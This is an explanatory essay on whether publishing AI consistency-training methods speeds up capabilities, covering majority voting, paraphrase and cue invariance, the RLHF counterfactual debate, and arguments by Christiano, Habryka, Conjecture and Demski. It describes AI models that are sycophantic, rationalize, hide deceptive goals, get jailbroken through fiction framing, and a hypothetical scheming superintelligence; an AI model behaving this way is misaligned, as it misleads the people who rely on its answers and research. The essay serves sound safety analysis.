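# Would safety researchers speed up AI by publishing consistency methods that developers already want?

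## What counterfactual impact and consistency research mean

Consistency research in AI safety aims to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contradict themselves less. A model may answer the same question differently each time, or change its answer when the user rewords the question or hints at a preferred reply. Researchers build tests that expose these contradictions and training methods that reduce them. The companies that develop the most capable models want much of this too, because their customers do. A safety researcher who finds such a method therefore has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets colleagues check and use the method, and might make deployed models safer, but it might also speed up the growth of AI capabilities in general, which many safety researchers would prefer to be slower.

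The counterfactual impact of publishing a method is how much better or worse things turn out than they would have without publication. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an 80,000 Hours article on career choice, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages their spine in the process. The paramedics would have saved the person without damaging their spine, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal injury. The article also points out that in a crowded field, somebody else would probably have done the work soon afterwards.

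### Five kinds of consistency

"Consistency" covers at least five objectives, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for the next.

The simplest kind of consistency is agreement across samples. A language model picks its words partly at random, so ten runs of one arithmetic problem might give 42 seven times and 41 three times. Majority voting, also called "self-consistency", means sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) counts it among the most widely used ways of running a finished model. The same idea applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed.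 The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when they all succeed or all fail.

In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, agreement across paraphrases means that a customer who types "end my plan" gets the same treatment as one who types "cancel my subscription". Models often fail at this. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the average model gave the same answer to every paraphrase for roughly 70% to 85% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers 13 models with sampling randomness switched off. These models answered the original question correctly and a rephrasing wrongly, and in many cases the reverse. The reverse case matters for the publishing question because a model that fails on the original wording but succeeds on a paraphrase already has the ability to answer. A method that made it answer both wordings correctly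 would raise its test scores without teaching it anything new.

Cue invariance means giving the same response whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give an example in which the user says they like answer A, then asks "What is 2+2?", where A is 5. A model that picks A is sycophantic because it agrees with the user instead of giving the answer it otherwise would. The cue can also be a disguise. A model may refuse a direct request for help with a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Irpan and colleagues train models to answer the prompt with the cue as they would have answered it without the cue.

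Logical consistency between beliefs is a broader requirement than agreement across paraphrases. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), the source of this example, gives a general rule that whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Paraphrases are the simplest case, where P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers match". The paper applies the rule to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change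 who should win, yet in about a fifth of 200,000 such positions the engine's evaluation moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in a few it changed drastically.

Finally, in self-verification, a model checks its own answer or reasoning before or after giving it. For example, after dividing 391 by 17 and getting 23, it might multiply 23 by 17 to check the result. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies two ways of training on such checks. In the first, the model drafts a response, reviews and revises it, and is trained on the revised version. In the second, the model scores its own response from 0 to 5 and is trained on the response with the score attached.

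Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, also give a definition of consistency training that takes in most of this. Take a prompt x and two ways of varying how the model meets it, τ₁ and τ₂: two random samples, two phrasings, or a version with a cue and a version without. Let f be the model's output or some part of its internal state, and let d measure how far apart two such results are. Training then pushes down the average of

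d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ).

The method is cheap and easy to scale because nobody has to write a correct answer for each prompt, so developers like it.

### Agreement without truth

The expression above has no term for the right answer, which is the main weakness of this family of methods. In majority voting, for example, a model might answer a question ten times and be right four times. The right answer wins if the six wrong answers are all different, but if they are all the same, the wrong answer wins six to four, a margin that can be mistaken for confidence.

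A model's wrong answers to the same problem often match. Althoubi ran the open-weight model Qwen3, at two sizes, with its reasoning mode on and then off and everything else unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model, the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems. Voting did not get much worse overall, because reasoning also made the set of problems that the model mostly got wrong about 2.7 times smaller. The reasoning model is therefore right more often, but on the problems where it errs, agreement among its answers is weaker evidence that they are correct.

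Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how unreliable that evidence can be. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so this figure shouldn't be read as a current error rate. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in every condition Ding tried, but the correlation was never above 0.6, so agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

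For agents, consistency seems to become a misleading sign of correctness on hard tasks, where it would be most useful. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent behaviour went with correct answers for all four models overall, but the pattern reversed for three of them on the hard tasks. Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on those tasks, and the graders' matching rule scored 52 of them as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently, so roughly six in ten of the consistent cases were actually wrong.

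*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with equal medical knowledge on benchmarks, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. The relationship held between models but not within any single one, so it doesn't prove that training a given model for consistency would make it err more. It is still a reason not to treat consistency as a proxy for quality when choosing a model. Correcting contradictions also doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers ways to repair contradictions about simple relations of time and space, but reports no effective way to secure both self-consistency and agreement with reality.

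### Two groups of buyers

Safety researchers want consistency for reasons that have little to do with test scores. One reason is honesty. Fluri and colleagues assume that a system with a deceptive goal will find it harder to keep its false answers consistent than to report what it believes, so contradictions may expose a lie, though a sufficiently careful liar would avoid them. Consistency also helps with oversight, meaning human supervision of systems whose work humans cannot fully check. No person can check a superhuman chess engine's evaluation of a position, but a beginner can see that a rotated board is the same board and should get the same evaluation. Safety researchers also hope to hand over part of their own research to AI systems. An assistant whose reading of an experiment shifts towards whatever its supervisor hopes to find would be worse than no assistant, and cue invariance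 is meant to correct that fault.

Customers pay for something close to this, called reliability. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to distinguish reliability from average accuracy. In their account, a reliable system behaves repeatably, withstands small changes and fails predictably. They give commercial reasons for wanting this: users lose trust in an agent that approves a request one day and denies it the next, auditors struggle with an agent that takes different steps each time, and fluctuating costs are hard to budget for.

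Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed systems. Reliability was the top difficulty. About 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their first priority, against 3% for governance. Teams coped by limiting how much agents did on their own, and 68% of the systems took ten steps or fewer before a human intervened. Each intervention takes somebody's time, so an agent that needed fewer would be worth more.

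The demand has continued since. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% let them make certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, but the same companies kept investing in tools to evaluate reliability. There is also demand for cue invariance. Allison, in *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?*, treats sycophancy as a drag on efficiency for firms that use AI.

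### Capability externalities and differential progress

When safety researchers and customers want the same improvement, work on safety can make models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a capabilities externality. In their example, a researcher trying to raise some measure of safety might produce a model that improves only on that measure, or one that also becomes more intelligent in general. The second model may not be safer on balance, because greater intelligence can help safety or harm it.

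Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of truthfulness applies almost unchanged to consistency. A model becomes more truthful if it becomes more accurate, if its stated confidence better matches how often it is right, or if it becomes more honest. Because accuracy is a general capability, they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. Similarly, a voting method that raises exam scores has an obvious externality, while a method that only stops a model from flattering its user may have a small one.

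They ask instead for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities rather than advancing both. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom was thinking of nanotechnology and machine intelligence, among other things, and wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire that authors can attach to a paper, and Fluri and colleagues filled it in for their consistency checks. To explain how the work improved safety more than capabilities, they wrote, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." In effect, they published a way to measure inconsistency without recommending a way to fix it. They said the work could still speed up capabilities if people later tried to make systems pass the checks, but they thought their paper was unlikely to cause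 this.

### How much time one paper gains

A simple model helps to show what the disagreement is about. The speed-up from publishing a method is roughly

time gained for capabilities = chance that publication causes adoption × share of the overall rate of progress the method adds × lead time.

Lead time is how much earlier a method becomes available because this researcher published it. Suppose a method speeds up progress by 2% and developers get it six months early. In those six months, the field makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 6.12 months, a gain of about three and a half days. The gain then stops growing, because somebody else would have come up with the method by that point. If there is only a 30% chance that developers adopt the method because of the paper, the expected gain is about one day.

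The numbers in both cases below are illustrations, not estimates of any real paper.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that publication causes adoption | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of the rate of progress added | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Lead time | 6 months | 24 months |
| Expected time gained for capabilities | about 1 day | about 2 months |

Each input in the high case is at most five times its value in the low case, but the result is more than fifty times as large. People who differ moderately on each factor can therefore disagree strongly about whether to publish.

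All three inputs are open to dispute. The chance of adoption depends on whether developers read outside work, can use it, and don't already have something as good in-house. Lead time depends on how many others are pursuing the same idea, and a long lead makes no difference if nobody acts on the work. A contributor to *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that Gregor Mendel changed little despite being far ahead, because his laws of heredity were neglected for decades until several other scientists rediscovered them.

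The share is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody observes how fast the field would have progressed without a given method. A larger share also tends to mean a shorter lead time. If a method would add a tenth to the pace of the whole field, many well-funded teams have reason to look for it, and they are unlikely to need two more years to find it. The high case therefore requires a method that is both very valuable and widely overlooked. Such methods exist, but a researcher should have a specific reason to think they've found one.

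The formula fits methods that speed up the pace of research. A method that gives a single fixed improvement puts the field ahead only until others would have found it. If more capable models in turn speed up AI research, the gain could be larger than the formula's estimate. A hundred papers that each speed up AI by one day would also add up to more than three months if their effects don't overlap, so a choice that looks harmless for one researcher may not look harmless as a policy for the whole field.

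Safety benefits should be counted in the same way. They depend on whether developers adopt the method because of the paper, how much it lowers the risk, and how long developers would otherwise have gone without it. A researcher who argues that publishing does no harm because developers would have built the method within six months can't also claim credit for all the safety it will ever provide, since the short lead time reduces both the harm and the benefit. Publishing is clearly better when developers would soon have built the part that sells, such as agreement across samples, but would have left the honesty checks for years. The method may also make models less safe, since a model can be consistently wrong.

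## The case for publishing because developers would build it anyway

One reason to publish is that developers would probably find the same methods soon anyway. They make money from models that don't contradict themselves, and they employ large teams to improve those models. These teams see the same failures in their own products that safety researchers see from outside. If a remedy is easy to describe and inexpensive to try, somebody at a developer will probably try it within months.

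Safety researchers are also a small part of the AI field, and most of them aren't trying to make models more capable. Any progress in capabilities they cause by accident should be small compared with what the rest of the field produces. On this view, a researcher who withholds a consistency method delays AI by days at most, and keeps colleagues from testing the method or building on it.

### RLHF as the precedent

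Safety researchers have already had this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers, and engineers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, leading the team for part of that time, because he thought it would help make AI safe. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Christiano published a defence of the work in January 2023.

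In his view, the simplest plausible ways of making AI safe involve training a model on people's judgments of what it does. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on. He wanted to show that they weren't, so that the field could move on to harder problems, such as answers that look good to a human judge but are bad.

Christiano then turned to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes his central claims and attacks this kind of reasoning. He argued that RLHF mattered little to developers' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. It would matter more as models improved, but by then so many people would have reason to develop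 it that somebody certainly would. In general, he expected the capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, they aren't aiming at speed, and each extra person in a crowded field adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

He also doubted that slowing AI down this way was wise, even if it worked. He wrote that refusing to make models do what people want is like opposing a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. And if developers left an easy improvement unused, they would probably catch up later in a rush.

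In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten. He thought he had raised the pace by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since a 0.3% speed-up over four years comes to about four days.

### The ten-billion-dollar reply

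Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted this because of ChatGPT. It was the most successful AI product so far, and as far as he could tell, RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT's success had started a race between Google and Microsoft, which Habryka thought had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also denied that RLHF was inevitable, since no lab focused on capabilities had built its own version except Anthropic, which employed many of the people who had developed RLHF.

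Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same effect without RLHF by training it on examples of good dialogue. He also thought the public would have noticed the improvement before long anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, so the right question was how much money had come in earlier and by how long. He complained that if every milestone got as much credit as Habryka proposed, the credits would add up to far more than 100%.

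The disagreement then shrank. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that estimate, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does.

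Both figures are guesses about the effect of releasing a product. RLHF accounts for only part of that effect, though Habryka put its share at half or more, and published papers about RLHF must account for even less. Publishing a consistency method also doesn't involve releasing the world's most popular chatbot. Still, even Christiano's low figure for the release is longer than the few days he had estimated for his own work, and the effect came through investment, which his first argument hardly considered. A method can speed up AI by making a product attractive to investors even if it adds little to what the model can do.

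How much RLHF itself contributed is still in dispute. The 2026 essay *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, sides with Habryka. It cites OpenAI's report that human raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than a hundred times its size. It also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which apparently had no RLHF training and gave erratic and hostile replies when it came out in early 2023. But what raters liked may not be what drew in the public. Sydney's behavior may only show that Microsoft trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not. Other groups were also publishing ways to make language models follow instructions at about this time, so some kind of usable chatbot was coming, though it might have been worse.

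*What just happened?* makes the argument more awkward by suggesting that some of the "others" who would have built the method anyway may also have cared about safety. ChatGPT grew partly out of WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, and part of the case for it was that a model able to look things up might be more honest. As evidence that somebody else would have used RLHF, Christiano named John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if his colleagues had argued against it. Suppose five groups each build a method because the other four would build it anyway. Each is right about the other four, but if all five had held back, nobody would have built it at that point.

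A researcher who relies on this argument should therefore ask who the competitors are. For consistency, they now include product teams that have paying customers and no safety reason to hold back. This makes the argument stronger for consistency today than it was for RLHF in 2017.

### Does a small head start grow?

Conjecture calls "others will do it soon" a dangerous argument, for three reasons.

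The first is that the field misses things. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. "Don't assume that something seemingly obvious to you is obvious to everyone," Conjecture warns in the essay. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and the delay drastically slowed progress. A commenter on the essay disagreed, saying that the labs had discussed the idea many times and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it. If so, publicizing it earlier would have made little difference. Conjecture's point about commercial pressure has also weakened, because developers now face a great deal of pressure to make models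 reliable.

Conjecture's second reason is that progress compounds. If capabilities grow exponentially, a small push now makes a large difference later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* illustrates this with a graph in which a slight early rise brings catastrophe much closer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments that the graph's "small increase" equaled all the progress the rest of the field would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. He added that on an exponential curve, compounding doesn't increase the time gained.

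The algebra is short. Let capability at time t be C₀·e^(kt), and suppose a method multiplies it by (1 + g). Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

ln(1 + g) / k.

In this expression, the time saved doesn't depend on the milestone's date. If capability doubles every year and a method adds 2%, the field reaches every later level about ten days sooner, whether that level is two years away or ten. The danger depends on when AI reaches a certain level, so the method brings it forward by about ten days, even though the absolute gap between capability with and without the method widens. Conjecture had that gap in mind when it answered that $2 billion growing at 20% a year is worth far more after ten years. If growth were faster than exponential, a 2% gain would save more days early on, when the rest of the field would take longer to make the same gain. Conjecture didn't work out such a case,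 and said that more equations wouldn't be a good use of its time.

Its third reason is the strongest. If every safety researcher argues that their own contribution is negligible, the contributions add up. Shah's algebra doesn't address this because it covers only one contribution at a time. An answer would have to estimate the combined effect of all safety researchers.

Conjecture wrote in the same comments that it was concerned about safety research advancing capabilities as a side effect, but that its main target was deliberate capabilities work that people justify as good for safety. A paper on sycophancy is far from that kind of work, though a paper that improves majority voting and mentions safety in its introduction is closer.

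### An estimate for the whole field

Another comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* supplies such an estimate. It multiplies three factors:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The comment uses 1% to 10%.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the issue, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The comment uses 10%.
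- C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The comment uses 10.

The capability cost of safety work, as a share of its value, is then A × B × C, or 1% to 10%.

A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety, shows why these factors belong together. Each safety researcher supplies 2% of all safety research. If one of them also contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher does, that is about 0.01% of capabilities research, a share roughly 200 times smaller. Even if each percentage point of capabilities research matters ten times as much as one of safety research, the harm is only about 5% of the benefit.

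The commenter thought even 1% to 10% was too high, and preferred about 1%. They argued that research accounts for less than a third of what brings advanced AI closer, while better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people account for the rest. They also argued that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics to avoid externalities, they would crowd into the remaining ones and get in each other's way. The commenter estimated that this would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less of everything.

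Nearly all the disagreement is about B. The commenter reported that many people in the safety community seem to put B near 1, or nearer 10 for good safety work. The harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the work's value if B is 1, and to at least its full value if B is 10. Nobody in the discussion measured B, and the estimate comes from someone who already considered externalities minor when choosing projects.

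Some evidence suggests that B has been high for certain people. *What just happened?* describes how Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors and argued, among other things, that better safety research required more capable models. Christiano thought there was a better case against the safety community for its members' work on training large language models than for RLHF. A head count understates the influence of such people. But they sped up AI by deciding to build bigger models, which a researcher does not do by publishing a safety method.

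For consistency research, both B and the assumed value of the work need adjusting. B is an average over all safety work, including theory that no developer would use. It must be higher for a method that developers want, and may be near 1 for a better voting scheme that raises test scores, since a capabilities researcher might have written the same paper. The calculation also assumes that safety research produces safety. According to the same comment, people who call a project harmful often just mean that it doesn't help, and should say so. If a consistency method delivers only a tenth of the safety of an average safety project, its harm relative to its benefit rises tenfold, from 1–10% to 10–100%. If B is also near 1, the harm could be several times the benefit.

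The figures are also from early 2023. The commenter expected C to rise as more of the world began preparing for advanced AI, because losing time would then mean losing more preparation. That has presumably happened, so the same calculation would give a somewhat higher result today.

Even so, the estimate is a fair answer to Conjecture's third reason, because it already includes the combined effect of all safety researchers. If its inputs are roughly right, the field as a whole can publish without worrying much. An individual researcher still has to judge whether their own paper is close to the average.

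### The benefit is only brought forward too

A short lead time shrinks the benefit of publishing along with the harm. One of Christiano's critics told him that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his own work had achieved nothing for safety either. Habryka recalled that in earlier conversations, people had defended RLHF research by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody else was bound to do it.

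Christiano's reply was that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect most science and engineering ever has. That is a reasonable position, but it applies to both sides of the account. Suppose publication brings a method forward by L months, and in each of those months the method does s units of good for safety and h units of harm by speeding up capabilities. The net effect is

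L × (s − h).

A small L makes the result small, but it can't turn a negative result positive. So if developers would build the method anyway, that is a reason to think the decision matters little. A researcher who wants to show that publishing is good still has to argue that s is larger than h.

For RLHF, s depended on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano hoped they would move on to more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which models argue against each other so that a human can judge questions too hard to judge alone. He later conceded that most of this follow-up work didn't go well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected some of it to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. Some of the lead time that safety researchers gained from RLHF therefore went unused. Christiano admitted that they could have waited for others to develop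 RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, and he called this the best argument he knew against the value of his work.

If a consistency paper gives the field a method six months early, somebody has to be ready to use it for safety work during those months. Otherwise the early start mostly benefits customers.

The symmetry no longer holds if developers would have built something different. Suppose that without the paper they would have adopted a version that does only r units of good a month and kept it for D months before improving it. Publication then gains a further D × (s − r) units of good, and D can be much longer than L. Christiano made this kind of claim about RLHF. He thought it good to steer developers away from a collection of hacks and towards a clean method that lets them change what the model is rewarded for.

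A published consistency method could plausibly be better than the one developers would build themselves. A developer that wants steady answers could simply reward agreement, and might end up with a model that is consistently wrong. A safety researcher might publish a method that also tests whether the shared answer is true. If developers adopted all of it, the improvement could last years longer than the head start it gave them. But they may adopt only the part that helps sell their product and leave out the test. The published method may also be worse than what they would have built, in which case the damage would last just as long. The claim therefore needs evidence about which method developers would otherwise build, not just evidence that they would build one.

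### How far the precedent carries over

In 2017, RLHF took a lot of resources, and it wasn't obvious which developers would want it. Most consistency methods need few resources, and developers already want them. Lead times should therefore generally be shorter than they were for RLHF, though the five kinds of consistency differ considerably.

The argument is strongest for agreement across samples. Majority voting is already widely used, and developers can see immediately whether a new variant raises their scores. The same is true of self-verification on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Publishing work on these methods probably does little harm, but by the symmetry argument it probably also does little good, unless the paper warns of a fault that developers would have missed.

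Developers also have a commercial reason to make models respond consistently to paraphrases, though it is slightly weaker. Customers notice when rewording a request changes the treatment they get, and a developer can generate thousands of rewordings. But a developer may fix only the phrasings its customers use, so a published method that works on unusual wordings could provide something developers would otherwise have been slow to build.

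Cue invariance resembles RLHF most closely in that developers' own staff work on it. Irpan and colleagues are at Google DeepMind, and Christiano was at OpenAI. When a developer's staff find a method, the developer has it immediately, and publication only changes when its rivals get it. Whether the rivals would have built it anyway depends on the cue. Business customers complain about models that echo the user's opinion. Fewer of them are likely to ask for a model that behaves the same whether or not the prompt suggests a test, which a safety researcher would care about more.

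The argument that developers would build it anyway is hardest to defend for logical consistency between beliefs. Few customers check whether a model's odds for the World Cup fit together, so publication could come years before developers would build the method themselves. The safety benefit would last as long, and the harm may be small if the method adds little to what models can do. But a lack of buyers today is weak evidence that a method will stay commercially unimportant. In 2017, most machine learning researchers thought RLHF was impractical, and five years later it was part of the most successful AI product in the world.

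## The case for advancing consistency even if capabilities speed up

Some researchers accept that publishing a consistency method may speed up AI, but would publish it anyway. They expect AI systems to do much of the remaining safety research. A system that is sycophantic, fails to use information it has, or gives explanations that hide gaps in its reasoning would do that research badly, and people might act on the results. These researchers would therefore accept AI arriving a little sooner if it were more coherent.

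Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of rational agents, made this case in his February 2025 essay *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, though he called the argument conjectural. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output, and Demski worries about the kind that looks right but isn't.

### Convincing but wrong safety research

Demski's premise comes from John Wentworth, another safety researcher. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes early transformative AI, which is about as capable as a human and can speed up research, from the far more capable superintelligence that comes later. Many safety plans rely on the early AI to work out how to make the later AI safe. Wentworth thinks disaster would typically happen because this research is wrong and nobody notices. He considers this a bigger danger than scheming, in which early AI secretly works against its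 developers.

In his story, a company asks its AI how to make a superintelligence safe, and the AI produces a plan that looks sound. The company can't test the plan without building the superintelligence, which is the dangerous step. Its safety team has only worked on much weaker models, so it would struggle to find the flaw. The company adopts the plan, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or not at all.

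Some of Wentworth's variants involve faults that consistency methods are meant to correct. In one, the AI is sycophantic and comes up with clever arguments that the team's favorite ideas will work. In another, the team asks the AI to attack its own proposal. The resulting arguments satisfy the team but have fatal gaps, because an argument that persuades a few people is easier to find than a real solution. Self-verification could fail the same way if the model only gets better at sounding as though it has checked.

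Demski, unlike Wentworth, concluded from this that researchers should make models more coherent. He did so partly because of his own experience with mathematics. When he asked models to prove something new, they gave him plausible arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He concluded that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct.

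Models have become far better at proofs since then. They now solve long-open problems and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check, which is the test Demski suggested for catching subtle errors. His evidence from mathematics is therefore out of date, but his worry still applies to questions that no computer can check, such as whether a plan will keep a superintelligence safe.

### Four properties of a coherent model

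Demski names four properties that he thinks models need before people rely on them for this work.

Demski wants a model's values to apply outside conversations about values. A model may reason well about a moral question, but the same concepts should also guide it when it writes software. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse, show that current models fall short. Cue invariance would help by stopping a disguised request from changing the model's response, but Demski notes that preventing jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily make a model's values apply in everything it does.

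He also wants beliefs to propagate between contexts. A model might correctly explain, when asked, that a statistical test requires independent measurements, but then apply that test to repeated measurements of one system when it analyzes an experiment. A model whose beliefs propagated would follow the rule in its analysis without a reminder. This is close to logical consistency between beliefs, but it also requires the model to use the relevant knowledge when it is needed.

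The third property is a preference for reasons over rationalizations. A model should readily correct its mistakes, and should follow an argument to its conclusion instead of choosing the conclusion first and then defending it. If it can't prove a claim by valid steps, it should abandon the proof rather than use an invalid step.

Finally, a model should be able to identify the limits of its knowledge. Demski thinks this is hard for language models because they assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and these mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model might split evenly between "in 1912" and "in 1913" because it is uncertain about the year, or between "in 1912" and "during 1912" because either wording would fit. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and Demski blames this for models making things up.

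Coherence in this sense requires much more than agreement among a model's answers. The answers could match every time and still contain rationalizations of the same mistake. So an argument for Demski's four properties doesn't necessarily support every method that researchers call consistency training.

Demski suggests borrowing from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. The theory gives formal guarantees about the quality of the reasoning, which nobody can give for today's reasoning models. Demski reports that several people he knows have long thought that bringing these ideas into mainstream AI is risky because it would speed up capabilities.

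### One method, two worlds

When a commenter asked for an example of something worth publishing, Demski described two hypothetical worlds. In both, a researcher invents a version of "belief propagation" for language models. If a model shows that it knows something in one context, the method ensures that it uses that knowledge in almost every other relevant context.

In the first scenario, the researcher keeps belief propagation secret to avoid speeding up capabilities. Two years later, a model called GPT-7 proposes safety measures and argues for them with superhuman skill. The measures are inadequate but become standard. If the researcher publishes belief propagation only then, nobody notices it among everything else. Developers build a few more generations of AI using these measures, the resulting superintelligence turns out to be a schemer, and humanity dies out.

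In the second world, the researcher publishes the method immediately, and it replaces reinforcement learning as the main way to build reasoning models. Two years later, GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically instead of promoting them. Good arguments beat bad ones far more often because the AI systems in the debate use all their knowledge. AI progress is faster than in the first world, but much safer.

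Demski admits that this method is unrealistically good. The story also depends on a long lead time. If developers would have found belief propagation themselves six months later, the researcher's secrecy would have made little difference by the time GPT-7 appeared, and both worlds would probably have ended the same way.

The commenter who had asked for the example would still have kept the method secret, and thought a developer would probably listen later if its inventor showed on small models that it cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten or more. Meanwhile, the inventor could share it with a few trusted people, and take it to the leading developers if they later made a serious joint effort on safety with only months left. Demski thought this plan was doomed because training runs would cost more by then and outsiders would find it harder to do anything significant. In Demski's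 view, a researcher who eventually wants developers to listen should start early.

### Speed against survival

Demski expects work against slop to speed up capabilities, but he rejects judging it by whether safety or capabilities gains more, because he thinks that comparison leaves out how mistakes happen. "Anti-slop AI helps everybody make less mistakes," he wrote, while sloppy AI persuades people to make more.

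Demski compared the choice to giving magic sneakers to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later. The sneakers make the teenager faster, but they also improve reaction time, eyesight and even wisdom. The teenager might reach the cliff sooner, or might stop at the edge. Demski would hand over the sneakers if the aim is to raise the teenager's chance of surviving to adulthood, rather than to prolong the teenage years.

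A simple inequality shows what this comparison requires. Let t be the number of months by which publication brings dangerous AI forward, and let v be how much one extra month of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe. Let q be how much the method lowers that chance by preventing mistakes. Publication makes survival more likely if

q > v × t.

Suppose, for illustration, that each extra month before AI arrives lowers the risk by half a percentage point. A paper that brings AI forward by one day then has to prevent about 0.02 percentage points of risk to make up for it, and one that brings AI forward by two months has to prevent one point. A method that replaces the standard way of building reasoning models might bring AI forward by a year, and would have to prevent six points. So the feature that makes belief propagation valuable in Demski's story also increases the risk it has to offset.

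Another commenter thought v was large and q was small. They expected people to use the less sloppy models as much for capabilities research as for safety research, which would leave safety at least as far behind, with less time to catch up. They conceded that better models might stop companies from trusting false solutions, but didn't think this was worth the lost time, because anyone looking for an excuse to race ahead can already find plenty.

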